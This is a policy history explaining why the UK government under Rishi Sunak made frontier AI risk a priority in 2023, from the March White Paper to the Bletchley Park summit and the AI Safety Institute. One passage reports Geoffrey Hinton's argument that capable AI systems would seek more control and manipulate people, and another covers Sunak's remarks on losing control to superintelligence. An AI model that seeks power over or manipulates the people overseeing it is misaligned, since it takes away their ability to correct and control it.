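# Why the UK government adopted frontier AI risk as a priority in 2023

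## What the British government did in 2023 and what needs explaining

In 2023 the British government made the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a national priority and a subject of diplomacy. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, began the year with a policy of encouraging AI for economic growth. By November he had hosted the first global summit on AI safety and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), describes Britain as less cautious than the European Union but more willing than the United States to address risks.

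Two parts of government matter most here. "No 10" is the prime minister's office at 10 Downing Street, where career officials work beside special advisers, political appointees who, unlike other civil servants, may give party-political advice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in February 2023, was responsible for AI policy. Michelle Donelan led it, and Chloe Smith covered her maternity leave that spring and summer. Outside government were the frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models. The three that recur in this report are OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022; Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London; and Anthropic, a younger American rival. Ministers at first spoke of "foundation models", which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many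 tasks. Later in the year they preferred "frontier AI", which covers only the most capable models at the time, which might have dangerous abilities their makers did not foresee.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of society, for example through a biological or cyber attack that AI helped someone carry out. Existential risk is the extreme end of that range, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A minister can worry about catastrophic risk without believing in existential risk, because a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot is a more familiar kind of threat than a machine that pursues its own aims.

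### The policy of March 2023

On 29 March 2023 Donelan presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (the White Paper) to Parliament. Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator and planned for Britain's existing regulators to each apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions. The principles would have no legal force at first. Ministers expected to require regulators to take account of them later, when Parliament had time, but might drop this requirement if the voluntary arrangement worked.

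The government planned to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Donelan's example was a chatbot, which carries little risk when it summarises a long article but much more when it gives medical advice.

Foundation models fitted this scheme badly. The White Paper acknowledged that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, was unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product built on it. It still called specific action "premature" because this might stifle innovation and slow adoption, and it warned against putting too much responsibility on the models' developers. It proposed monitoring instead. One option it put out for consultation was to track the computing power used to train models, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

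The White Paper lists existential risk, along with AI biosecurity, among the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central risk team in government would monitor. Its illustrative examples are more immediate harms: deepfake pornography, biased credit scoring, disinformation and phishing. The government therefore knew about the extreme risks by March, but it had not given them dedicated funding or made them part of its diplomacy.

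### Chronology

- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, issued an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model.
- 29 March: Donelan published the White Paper. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that more than 1,100 people had signed the pause letter.
- 24 April: Sunak and Donelan committed a first £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce, a body the government had announced the month before. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave "sovereign capabilities" and broad adoption as its main purposes, with safety alongside.
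- 1 May: Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google and warned publicly about the technology.
- 19–21 May: The leaders of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, met in Hiroshima. Sunak told reporters there that AI needed "guardrails", according to Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023).
- 24 May: Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street.
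- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, with the same three chief executives among its signatories.
- 7 June: Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn.
- 18 June: The government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the Taskforce. Safety research had by then become "a key focus", in the words of the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.
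- 1–2 November: Britain hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, where the United States and China both endorsed a declaration on frontier AI. The Taskforce became AISI.

The government announced the summit ten weeks after publishing the White Paper. Journalists noticed the change in position as it happened. On 31 May, The Guardian's *UK should play leading role on global AI guidelines* (2023) described the prime minister as rapidly shifting his position.

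The three public warnings of that spring asked for different things. The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for the most. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop by themselves. It also called for new regulatory authorities, oversight of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Ritchie and colleagues record that Hogarth signed it, some three months before he took a government post.

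Hinton contributed his authority more than a plan of action. In a post quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. Sara Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports the reasoning he gave two days after the news broke. He argued that someone would sooner or later build systems that can set their own intermediate goals. Such a system would find that gaining more control helps with almost any goal, and if it were also much cleverer than people, it would be very good at manipulating them. Hinton said he had no simple solution, and he thought it naive to expect anyone to stop development while companies and countries were competing.

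The extinction statement was the least demanding. Its single sentence makes reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't specify what anyone should do about it. That probably helps to explain who signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom is among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed under the pause letter. A government could also endorse the statement without halting anyone's business. Britain never adopted the pause and passed no law on frontier models in 2023. Shortly before the summit, Sunak was still saying that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The change that needs explaining is therefore in attention, money, diplomacy and technical capacity, and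 hardly at all in legal obligation.

### Why ChatGPT is not a sufficient explanation

The summit probably would not have happened without the alarm over ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023. But every government saw ChatGPT, so it cannot by itself explain why Britain acted differently from the others.

The G7 summit in Hiroshima is a useful comparison because its leaders had all lived through the same few months. *G7 summit calls for international AI standards*, in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, quotes an official there on a topic "seizing the attention of leaders" across these economies. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the leaders agreed on a working group on generative AI, with an agenda running from copyright to disinformation. Less than three weeks later, Sunak announced a summit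 on the most significant risks from AI, including those from frontier systems. The comparison is imperfect, since a text that seven governments must all accept will be blander than what any of them would write alone. Still, it suggests that alarm about ChatGPT did not automatically lead to alarm about extinction.

Britain was only months ahead of other governments, which were taking up frontier AI risk by other routes. In its February 2024 response to the White Paper consultation, the UK government claimed to be the first government to publish a formal assessment of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and called AISI the first state-backed body of its kind. But it was behind on legislation. The European Parliament added general-purpose systems to its draft AI Act in June 2023, and President Biden's executive order, which coincided with the summit, required American developers to report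 their largest training runs and their safety tests.

Britain was also an unlikely country to be ahead. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, it lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. An explanation therefore has to cover both why this government moved when it did and why it chose the most extreme risks over discrimination, copyright and jobs, which had larger constituencies.

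### Three explanations

One explanation is that Sunak came to believe the extreme risks were real. If so, there should be signs that he was concerned in private, preferably before the subject became politically useful, and that he made choices that hurt him politically. Speeches and summits are weaker evidence because they carry little political risk for a prime minister. A quarrel with his own party would be better evidence, as would continued work on the issue after media attention faded. The invitation to China may qualify, because hawks in the Conservative Party opposed it. But Sunak's team also thought that an agreement without China would mean far less, and a host who cared only about prestige could have reached the same view.

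A second explanation is that Britain, having left the EU, wanted a role in the world and a reason for technology companies to invest. If so, the record should contain many references to leadership and investment, safety announcements should coincide with news of jobs and offices, and ministers should avoid measures that might drive companies away. Critics read British policy this way at the time. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) described a search for a "digital Brexit dividend" and argued that some of the means threatened individual rights. He was criticising the White Paper and a data protection bill, though. The motive he describes would explain why Britain wanted to lead on something, but it is much less clear that it explains why Britain chose extinction risk. A defender of this view could reply that no larger power had yet taken the lead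 on extreme risk.

The third explanation is outside influence, from the frontier AI companies or from the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, institutes, funders and writers who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. If this is right, people, wording and proposals should be traceable to outside groups. Some of the wording is easy to trace. The UK government's summit announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), referred to experts who had warned "last week" that AI might endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do, a clear reference to the extinction statement of eight days earlier. Proposals can also be traced when an organisation submits them formally, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, did in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*.

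However, a similarity between two documents is weak evidence that one influenced the other. The pause letter and the White Paper both contain the idea of monitoring computing power, and they came out a week apart. A white paper takes longer than a week to draft, so it is much more likely that both drew on earlier research than that one copied the other. A convincing case for influence must also show how and when an idea reached the government. It should also distinguish the companies from the safety community, because their interests only partly overlap. Many in the safety community had just asked governments to stop the companies' main activity.

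More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An adviser may bring an idea into No 10, the prime minister may come to believe it, and the press office may then present it as British leadership. Private worry that began after a meeting with an AI executive would be evidence of both conviction and influence. The most useful evidence will be what we would expect under one explanation but not another.

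### How to weigh the evidence

Press releases show what ministers chose to say and when, but they are poor evidence of ministers' motives. An advocate of any of the three explanations could cite the summit announcement of 7 June. It includes a reference to a "global duty" to make the technology safe, a claim that leaving the EU lets Britain act "more quickly and agilely", and an echo of the extinction statement.

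Documents from the time nevertheless deserve more weight than later recollection, because nobody writing in May 2023 knew how November would turn out. The origin of the summit is an example. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 Politico article, write that the three chief executives argued in their meeting with Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit. The joint statement from that day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), describes Britain as "well placed to lead" the international discussion but does not mention a summit. The later account could still be true, since governments seldom announce an idea on the day they first hear it, but it rests on memory.

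Named testimony is likewise stronger evidence than anonymous briefing, because others who were present can contradict a named witness and readers can see what the witness stood to gain. Historians can have a stake too. Anderljung, who wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow* with two others, was also first author of a 2023 paper on "frontier AI regulation" that the history cites when it explains the term. The history is a good guide to the order of events, but its account of how much the AI safety community's ideas mattered is partly a participant's.

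## What the government had said and built before ChatGPT

Between 2017 and 2022, the governments of Theresa May and Boris Johnson wrote a good deal about AI, mostly about growth and ethics. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, Johnson's ministers also put a warning about the long-term risk of AI into official policy, but it led to very little.

### Ethics, growth and an early summit proposal

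May's 2017 Industrial Strategy made AI central to its plans for the post-Brexit economy. It promised that Britain would "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence" (quoted in Ritchie et al.). "Safe" meant something close to trustworthy, since the stated aim was to give citizens and businesses confidence. In April 2018 May's ministers agreed a Sector Deal worth nearly £1 billion with the industry. They also created the Office for AI to run policy across departments, an AI Council of outside advisers, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. None of these bodies worked mainly on extreme risk.

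A House of Lords select committee considered extreme risk from AI but set it aside in its 2018 report, *AI in the UK*. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the committee, led by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, discussed superintelligent machines that would far surpass human abilities, but judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Its members worried more about biased algorithms, data protection and the market power of a few large technology companies.

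The same committee proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to "establish international norms for the design, development, regulation and deployment" of AI, as Silicon UK reported. Part of the motive was Britain's standing. The committee had heard how far the country trailed the United States and China in investment, and it concluded that Britain could either define "a realistic role for itself" or end up a "passive observer". The UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) quotes Clement-Jones on the country's "unique opportunity" to lead others in developing AI ethically.

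No such summit took place by the deadline. Ritchie and colleagues present Bletchley as the eventual realisation of the idea, but they do not show that anyone planning the 2023 summit had the Lords' proposal in mind, and by then the subject had changed from ethical use to extreme danger. The proposal still shows that British politicians liked the idea of hosting an AI summit at a time when they thought superintelligence was a distraction.

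Johnson, who replaced May in July 2019, did mention human extinction in a speech at the United Nations that September. He asked whether AI would bring helpful robots to care for the old or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". It is hard to tell whether he was worried or trying to entertain the audience. Ritchie and colleagues note that the speech did not immediately lead to any policy.

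### The warning in the National AI Strategy

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was mainly a plan for growth. The University of Birmingham traces the strategy's origins to a 2017 report on growing the AI industry, and in the foreword ministers promise "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". But in a short section on long-term risk near the end, the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which could change Britain and other countries in ways nobody can predict. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. A non-aligned AGI would pursue aims that people do not share.

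In an earlier passage, the strategy describes concern about such systems as "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", and commits the government to take the possibility of AGI seriously and to steer the technology in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". This is a fuller statement than the White Paper made eighteen months later.

The strategy nevertheless put the subject second. The government's "first focus" would be on systems that already existed, and the text recalls that since the 1950s the great promises of AI had always stayed about twenty years away. The commitments were modest too:

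- Within six months, ministers would set up horizon scanning to make government more aware of AI safety.
- Over a year or more, they would work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks.
- The Office for AI would coordinate assessments of long-term risk across departments, including a look at how much technical expertise the government had.
- Central government would work with the security services to treat AI, including "more general AI", as a top-level security issue.

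These are mostly promises to find out more, and the passage includes no funding for them. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responded straight away with a joint statement. They commended the government for recognising long-term risks, but told it to fund its commitments in the coming Spending Review. Central monitoring of such risks was still only a plan in the March 2023 White Paper.

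### Who wrote the passage

The public record shows how the government prepared the strategy as a whole, but not who drafted the lines on AGI. The AI Council called for a national strategy in January 2021, then ran round tables and a survey to inform it, while officials in the Office for AI drafted it. The AI Council (2021) minutes for 18 May list members from DeepMind, Microsoft and the British AI company Faculty, and note a presentation on the strategy's emerging themes. They name diversity and public trust as cross-cutting themes and do not mention AGI, though they are brief and give no detail of the members' discussion.

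One of the observers that day was Logan Graham, from the data science team in No 10. In a CV published by the US Congress, Graham (2025) claims to have "conceived of" and written the National AI Strategy while a special adviser to the prime minister from July 2020 to July 2022. The claim is plausible, although people do inflate their CVs and a government strategy has many authors. Graham had just finished an Oxford doctorate in machine learning, and in 2020 had co-written a paper on how AI developers could make claims about their systems that outsiders could verify. In November 2022 Graham joined Anthropic to lead the team that tests its models for national security dangers. An adviser with that background would not have needed a lobbyist to explain AGI. In The Spectator's *Mind games*, the former adviser James Phillips recalls researchers who were frightened by their own work, which suggests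 that Graham was not the only person in Johnson's No 10 to hear worries about AI.

People outside government may also have influenced its thinking. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, came out in June 2021, three months before the government's AI strategy, and named the strategy as a place to deal with extreme risks. Its chapter on AI was by Jess Whittlestone of the Cambridge centre, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Oxford institute. They complained that the government was spending very little on the full range of risks that worried AI safety researchers. They asked for £600,000 a year to track progress in AI and £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into government.

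The strategy then promised "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI" and a review of the government's technical expertise. These promises fairly closely match two of the think tank's five recommendations. Another of the five, a commitment to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, has no counterpart among the strategy's ten actions on governance. The think tank's authors also had access to government, since Ord had advised No 10 and the Cabinet Office.

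However, officials were already presenting the strategy's themes in May, before *Future Proof* came out. Its authors may have made the same points in private earlier, but no document shows it. When Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the strategy, they did not say they had helped draft it. This is only weak evidence that they weren't involved, because people who help with a government document often keep quiet about it.

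The strategy's passage on AGI links to a 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article titled "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Whoever wrote the passage was drawing on the AI safety community's arguments, but from a magazine that anyone could read. It seems more likely that a sympathetic insider added the warning than that the think tank or the Cambridge centre secured it by lobbying, though *Future Proof* may well have shaped the promises on monitoring and expertise.

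### The retreat of July 2022

Ten months later the government published a paper on how existing regulators should handle AI, with quite a different emphasis. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI", and to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens on developers.

This did not formally contradict the strategy, since a medicines regulator has good reason to ignore AGI and ministers could have left the subject to the centre of government. But a catastrophe that has never happened is hypothetical almost by definition, so ministers had now told the bodies with legal powers to leave such risks alone. The strategy had given the central work on those risks no budget of its own. The White Paper took much the same position eight months later.

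### Laboratories and universities

Britain's most valuable assets for its later focus on frontier AI risk were mostly outside government. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, stayed there after Google bought it in 2014. Ministers regarded it mainly as a national success, and the 2021 strategy celebrates AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind also sat on the AI Council. So when a prime minister wanted to hear from one of the few companies at the frontier, its leaders were nearby and already known in Whitehall.

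Some university researchers had thought about extreme risk for years. Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) at Oxford. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues told a Lords inquiry, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, that the Cambridge centre exists to study and reduce risks of "human extinction or civilisational collapse". Ord told the same inquiry, in *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, that British planning for extreme risks was deficient in several key areas. Days after the AI strategy appeared, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) sent the Cabinet Office the Cambridge centre's advice on national resilience, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*.

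Covid had made officials more willing to listen. *Future Proof* points out that the last National Risk Register before the pandemic put the possible deaths from a new infectious disease at up to 100. In its Integrated Review of foreign and defence policy, published in March 2021, the government accordingly called for attention to unlikely but catastrophic threats, though Ord and colleagues found the review "surprisingly light on AI".

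The advice had limited effect at the time, but the government later drew recruits and contacts from the people who gave it. Leung, who co-wrote the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, is now chief technology officer of the renamed AI Security Institute and advises the prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Matt Clifford interviewed three of the report's contributors for a podcast episode, also called *Future Proof*, the week after its release, and two years later he was helping Sunak prepare the summit. Other countries had AI safety researchers, and the United States had more of the leading companies, but Britain was unusual in having a frontier laboratory in the same city as its government and two university centres each about an hour away by train.

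### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

The pandemic also gave Whitehall an example of how to move fast. In spring 2020 the government created the Vaccine Taskforce to find, buy and help manufacture a Covid vaccine. Johnson chose Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, to chair it. She reported directly to him and led a team of civil servants and people from industry. The taskforce committed money to several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and in December 2020 Britain became the first Western country to begin vaccinating the public.

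Sunak's Treasury funded the Vaccine Taskforce while he was chancellor, and his government named it as the model when it funded the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. The existing AI Council, by contrast, was an advisory group that met four times a year. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* urged ministers to dissolve the council and have the new taskforce report directly to the prime minister.

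The comparison is limited because the Vaccine Taskforce had a goal that everyone understood and a death toll that rose daily. Extreme AI risk had neither, and nobody could have said in 2022 what success would look like. The vaccine model also did not specify what an AI taskforce should be for, and ministers first used it for a body whose main purposes were national capability and adoption.

### How much the groundwork explains

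These assets largely explain how Britain could act so quickly once Sunak had decided to. The country already had a model for the type of organisation he needed, an established field of research and a company close by that was willing to talk to him. A country without them would have struggled to found a testing body and host a summit within the same year.

They do much less to explain why he decided to. Nearly all of them were in place by September 2021, and over the following year the government moved away from the subject. ChatGPT's release alone was not enough to change the government's priorities, because the White Paper came out four months later and still put growth first. The government had been writing since 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI, so that wish alone cannot explain a change in 2023. Nor can the safety community's access to government alone. By 2021 the community's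 central worry was in an official strategy, and at least one adviser in No 10 probably understood it well, yet the government still treated extreme risk as something to study further.

Sunak announced the money for the Taskforce, from which the AI Security Institute grew, a month before his 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled them telling him that the pace of progress surprised even them. The Star traces the institute to that meeting, but the earlier funding means the meeting cannot fully explain its origin.

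## How Rishi Sunak came to make extreme AI risk a personal priority

Sunak was interested in AI before he publicly expressed concern about it. On 13 February 2023 he met OpenAI to discuss using AI in public services, and saw a demonstration of a multimodal model, which can handle material such as images as well as text. The one-line entry for the meeting in the UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023) does not mention risk. Somebody may have raised it anyway, but the White Paper his ministers published six weeks later put growth first.

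### From growth to guardrails

Risk first appears in Sunak's official list of meetings on 24 April 2023, when he met DeepMind to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI and Britain's role in developing it (UK Government, *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023*, 2023). He committed the Taskforce's first £100 million the same day. This was a week before Hinton left Google and a month before the meeting with the three chief executives. Sunak had met two Silicon Valley investment firms, Greylock Partners and Andreessen Horowitz, earlier in April, but the listed subjects were investment, Britain's position as a technology centre and the future of AI in the country.

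The DeepMind entry is better evidence of private concern than a speech would be, because a line in a transparency table doesn't win votes. But the version now online dates from October 2023, by which time "frontier AI" was the government's preferred term, so an official may have reworded the description. A meeting with an AI company about AI risk also doesn't show whether Sunak was already worried or the company influenced him.

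The original record lists only DeepMind at Sunak's meeting on 24 April. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers on jobs they wanted to take, later wrongly listed OpenAI and Anthropic as attending too, in its *Advice Letter* (2025) on a post for Sunak at Microsoft. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on a post at Anthropic counts only one meeting between Sunak and that company, the roundtable in May.

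By 18 May Sunak was talking publicly about "guardrails" for AI. UKTN (2023) reported that he used the word on the plane to Japan, so he did not pick it up from the G7 leaders' talks, although Bloomberg noted that he had discussed AI regulation at a Council of Europe summit earlier that week. His tone had changed more than his policy. He defended Britain's "deliberately iterative approach" to regulation, which was also the White Paper's approach, and cited the online safety bill as proof that Britain could bring countries and companies together. The word "guardrails" does not imply a fear of extinction, since it could equally refer to protections against disinformation or faulty medical advice.

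Other ministers were hearing stronger warnings. On the same day, Alex Burghart, a minister in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, met Geoffrey Hinton to "discuss AI risks" (Cabinet Office, 2023). One of the most alarmed scientists in the field had therefore reached the government six days before the chief executives came to Downing Street, though there is no evidence that Burghart passed anything on to Sunak.

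### The meeting of 24 May

The most detailed account of that visit is TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, with some of their advisers, met Sunak and his officials in the cabinet room. The conversation began politely, with what AI could do for the British economy. Then Sunak surprised the visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. TIME attributes this part to two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. It adds that Sunak invited the three men to the summit and got each of them to agree to give his government early access to new models.

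The joint statement that the UK government released the same day is drier. It says Sunak made the points that AI could transform humanity for the better, that it needs guardrails, and that regulation must keep pace with it. It also says he and the executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". That wording comes from a summary agreed by four parties and is not a quotation from Sunak, and the summary does not show who raised existential threats. Sunak wrote on Twitter after the meeting that AI could "grow the economy" if developed safely, as quoted in Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together*.

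The phrase still mattered because the prime minister's office was now willing to tell the public that he had discussed existential risk with the people building AI. Eight weeks earlier, the White Paper had listed that risk among the unlikely dangers for a central team to monitor.

It is less clear how surprised those people were. The meeting's official purpose was to discuss "the risks and opportunities from frontier AI development", and the joint statement by the government and three companies had probably taken some preparation, so the executives presumably knew that risk would come up. They may not have expected the prime minister to press the point himself, after meeting many politicians who wanted to hear about jobs and investment. Sunak was still interested in those too. Two days later he met Google and its parent company, Alphabet, to discuss regulatory guardrails, Britain's strengths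 as a "technology superpower" and Google's investments in the country.

In a 2026 New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Sunak recalled the executives telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. He did not list extinction among those implications. In TIME's version, Sunak came to the meeting already worried and raised his concern with the executives, whereas he recalls them impressing on him how fast AI was moving. Both could be accurate, since the executives might well have answered a question about risk by talking about speed. But Sunak's account leaves more room for the companies' influence than TIME's, which favours personal conviction as the explanation.

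His memory may also have merged several conversations. At the end of the Bletchley summit, he made a very similar remark about the developers he had met over the previous two days, saying that the pace was unlike anything they had seen in their careers.

### The problem with the declaration

TIME's description of the declaration matches only one well-known document from that spring, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. But the statement was released on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so in TIME's account Sunak asked three men about their signatures on a statement that was not yet public.

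Sunak is also unlikely to have been asking why the three had signed the March pause letter. None of them was among its prominent signatories, and Altman had criticised it for lacking "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed (Fortune, 2023).

Sunak may have known about the statement in advance. Its organisers must have collected the signatures before 30 May, and an adviser or one of the companies could have shown No 10 the text. However, nobody seems to have said publicly when the three executives signed or whether Downing Street knew. Alternatively, TIME's sources, speaking well over a year later, may have attached the statement to the wrong conversation. This would be an ordinary mistake, because the government was echoing the statement in its summit announcement by 7 June, and anyone who had worked in No 10 that month would have remembered the two events as part of the same story.

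An honest mistake seems somewhat more likely, if only because early knowledge would have required a leak or a briefing, and there is no evidence of either. A mistake would not discredit the whole account, since the joint statement independently confirms that the meeting covered existential threats, and the official list of meetings confirms that risk was on the agenda. But it would make it unsafe to suggest that the declaration was what had worried Sunak by 24 May.

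If Sunak did see it early, somebody close to the Center for AI Safety or the companies would have had private access to Downing Street while policy was changing. TIME's story would then be literally true, but it would strengthen the case for outside influence at least as much as the case that Sunak acted from conviction.

### Extinction and loss of control

After 30 May Sunak could cite the statement openly, and his language became stronger. TIME records that at London Tech Week in June he told an industry audience that AI's pioneers were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all", and concluded that a country which led on AI had to lead on safety too. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that in October he was pressing other governments to describe AI at the summit as capable of "catastrophic harm". Getting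 other countries to accept a phrase takes more work than putting it in a speech, so this is slightly better evidence than the speech that he cared about the issue.

He gave his fullest account of the danger on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began with misuse. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that terrorists could use it to spread fear, and that criminals could use it for cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He then raised the possibility that humanity might lose control of AI completely, through what people sometimes call superintelligence. He placed this among "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

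Sunak used the word "extinction" once in the speech, when quoting the Center for AI Safety's statement. He immediately reassured listeners that this was not something to lose sleep over now, and added that some experts thought it would never happen.

Sunak argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious, even if the risks were uncertain and unlikely, and because leaders had a responsibility to take the risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning about them. He then argued that the developers should not be the only people testing their own models, because they were competing to build the best ones quickly and because only governments could properly assess threats to national security. He concluded that a state institute should test models, and he explicitly ruled out a rush to legislate.

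This reasoning does not require much belief in extinction. Somebody who put the chance of losing control at one in a thousand could accept every step, and so could somebody who worried only about bioweapons. Its reliance on what the developers said is easier to challenge, since a sceptic can answer that companies gain from making their products sound powerful. Sunak didn't address that objection, but he didn't simply take the companies at their word, because the institute's purpose was to check their claims.

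The speech also hints at Sunak's own inclinations. He told the audience that the "easy speech", the one in his heart, would have been about the opportunities of AI, and he later made "no apology for being pro-technology". He may have been advertising a hard choice, as politicians like to do, since he returned several times to the theme of doing what was right instead of what was easy. But the remark fits everything else known about him in early 2023. He seems to have added a concern about extreme risk to an older enthusiasm for technology, which he kept.

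*Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) reported that some in No 10 thought Sunak could score political wins on technology, because he was fluent where other politicians were hesitant. It also suggested that "Dr Doom" would have been an apt nickname at certain points in the speech. Political advantage would be a reason to give speeches about AI, but it is a weaker reason to give this one, since a prime minister can show his fluency just as well by talking about driverless cars and cancer drugs.

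### Stanford, finance and Silicon Valley

The usual biographical explanation is that Sunak was comfortable in the technology world. He took an MBA at Stanford University, in Silicon Valley, and managed hedge funds before entering politics. He told the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) that he had spent 14 years in financial services, including investing in a wide range of technology companies. The Independent reported that at the close of the Bletchley summit he said he wanted to "transpose" the entrepreneurial culture of places like Silicon Valley to Britain.

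This background does not explain the timing, because Sunak already had his Stanford degree when he was chancellor and when his government published a White Paper in March 2023 that treated rules for foundation models as premature. It also does not obviously lead to fear of AI, since Silicon Valley was home to many of the people most alarmed by the technology and many who thought the alarm absurd. In November 2023, Elon Musk told Sunak that some people there had never dealt with regulators and expected them to crush innovation.

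Sunak's background probably helps to explain whom he listened to. In his Royal Society speech, he relied heavily on the standing of the people giving the warning. He admired founders and was used to talking to them, and he seems to have taken what Altman and Hassabis said as testimony. A prime minister who distrusted technology executives might have taken it as marketing, or as a bid for regulation that would keep out smaller rivals. Sunak's background would also have made it easy for the companies to get a hearing, which is one reason why it is hard to separate his own conviction from their influence.

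### The evidence that he meant it

Apart from his speeches, the best evidence of Sunak's conviction is that he kept returning to the subject. The UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, July to September 2023* records that he discussed AI with Google in July and AI safety with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, in September. The meetings continued after the Bletchley summit. On 8 April 2024 he discussed AI safety with OpenAI and Britain's approach to the safety of AI models with Andreessen Horowitz. At the start of May he discussed current AI technologies with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By then the summit was six months past and the election he lost was two months away, so there was little publicity left to gain.

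The Cabinet Office told ACOBA in 2025 that Sunak had been the "main driving force" behind the summit. Officials had no obvious reason to flatter a former prime minister whose party was out of government. However, their description is about his effort and doesn't establish his motive.

These meetings were a few among hundreds, and several were as much about investment as about danger. The available evidence includes no private note from early 2023, and no named witness with nothing to gain, showing that Sunak worried about catastrophic risk before the companies or his advisers raised it with him. The diary therefore supports only the modest conclusion that his agenda came to include AI's risks as well as its opportunities some time between mid-February and late April. Risk then stayed on his agenda for as long as he was in office, which is longer than a passing publicity campaign would need.

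### Legacy and the interview with Elon Musk

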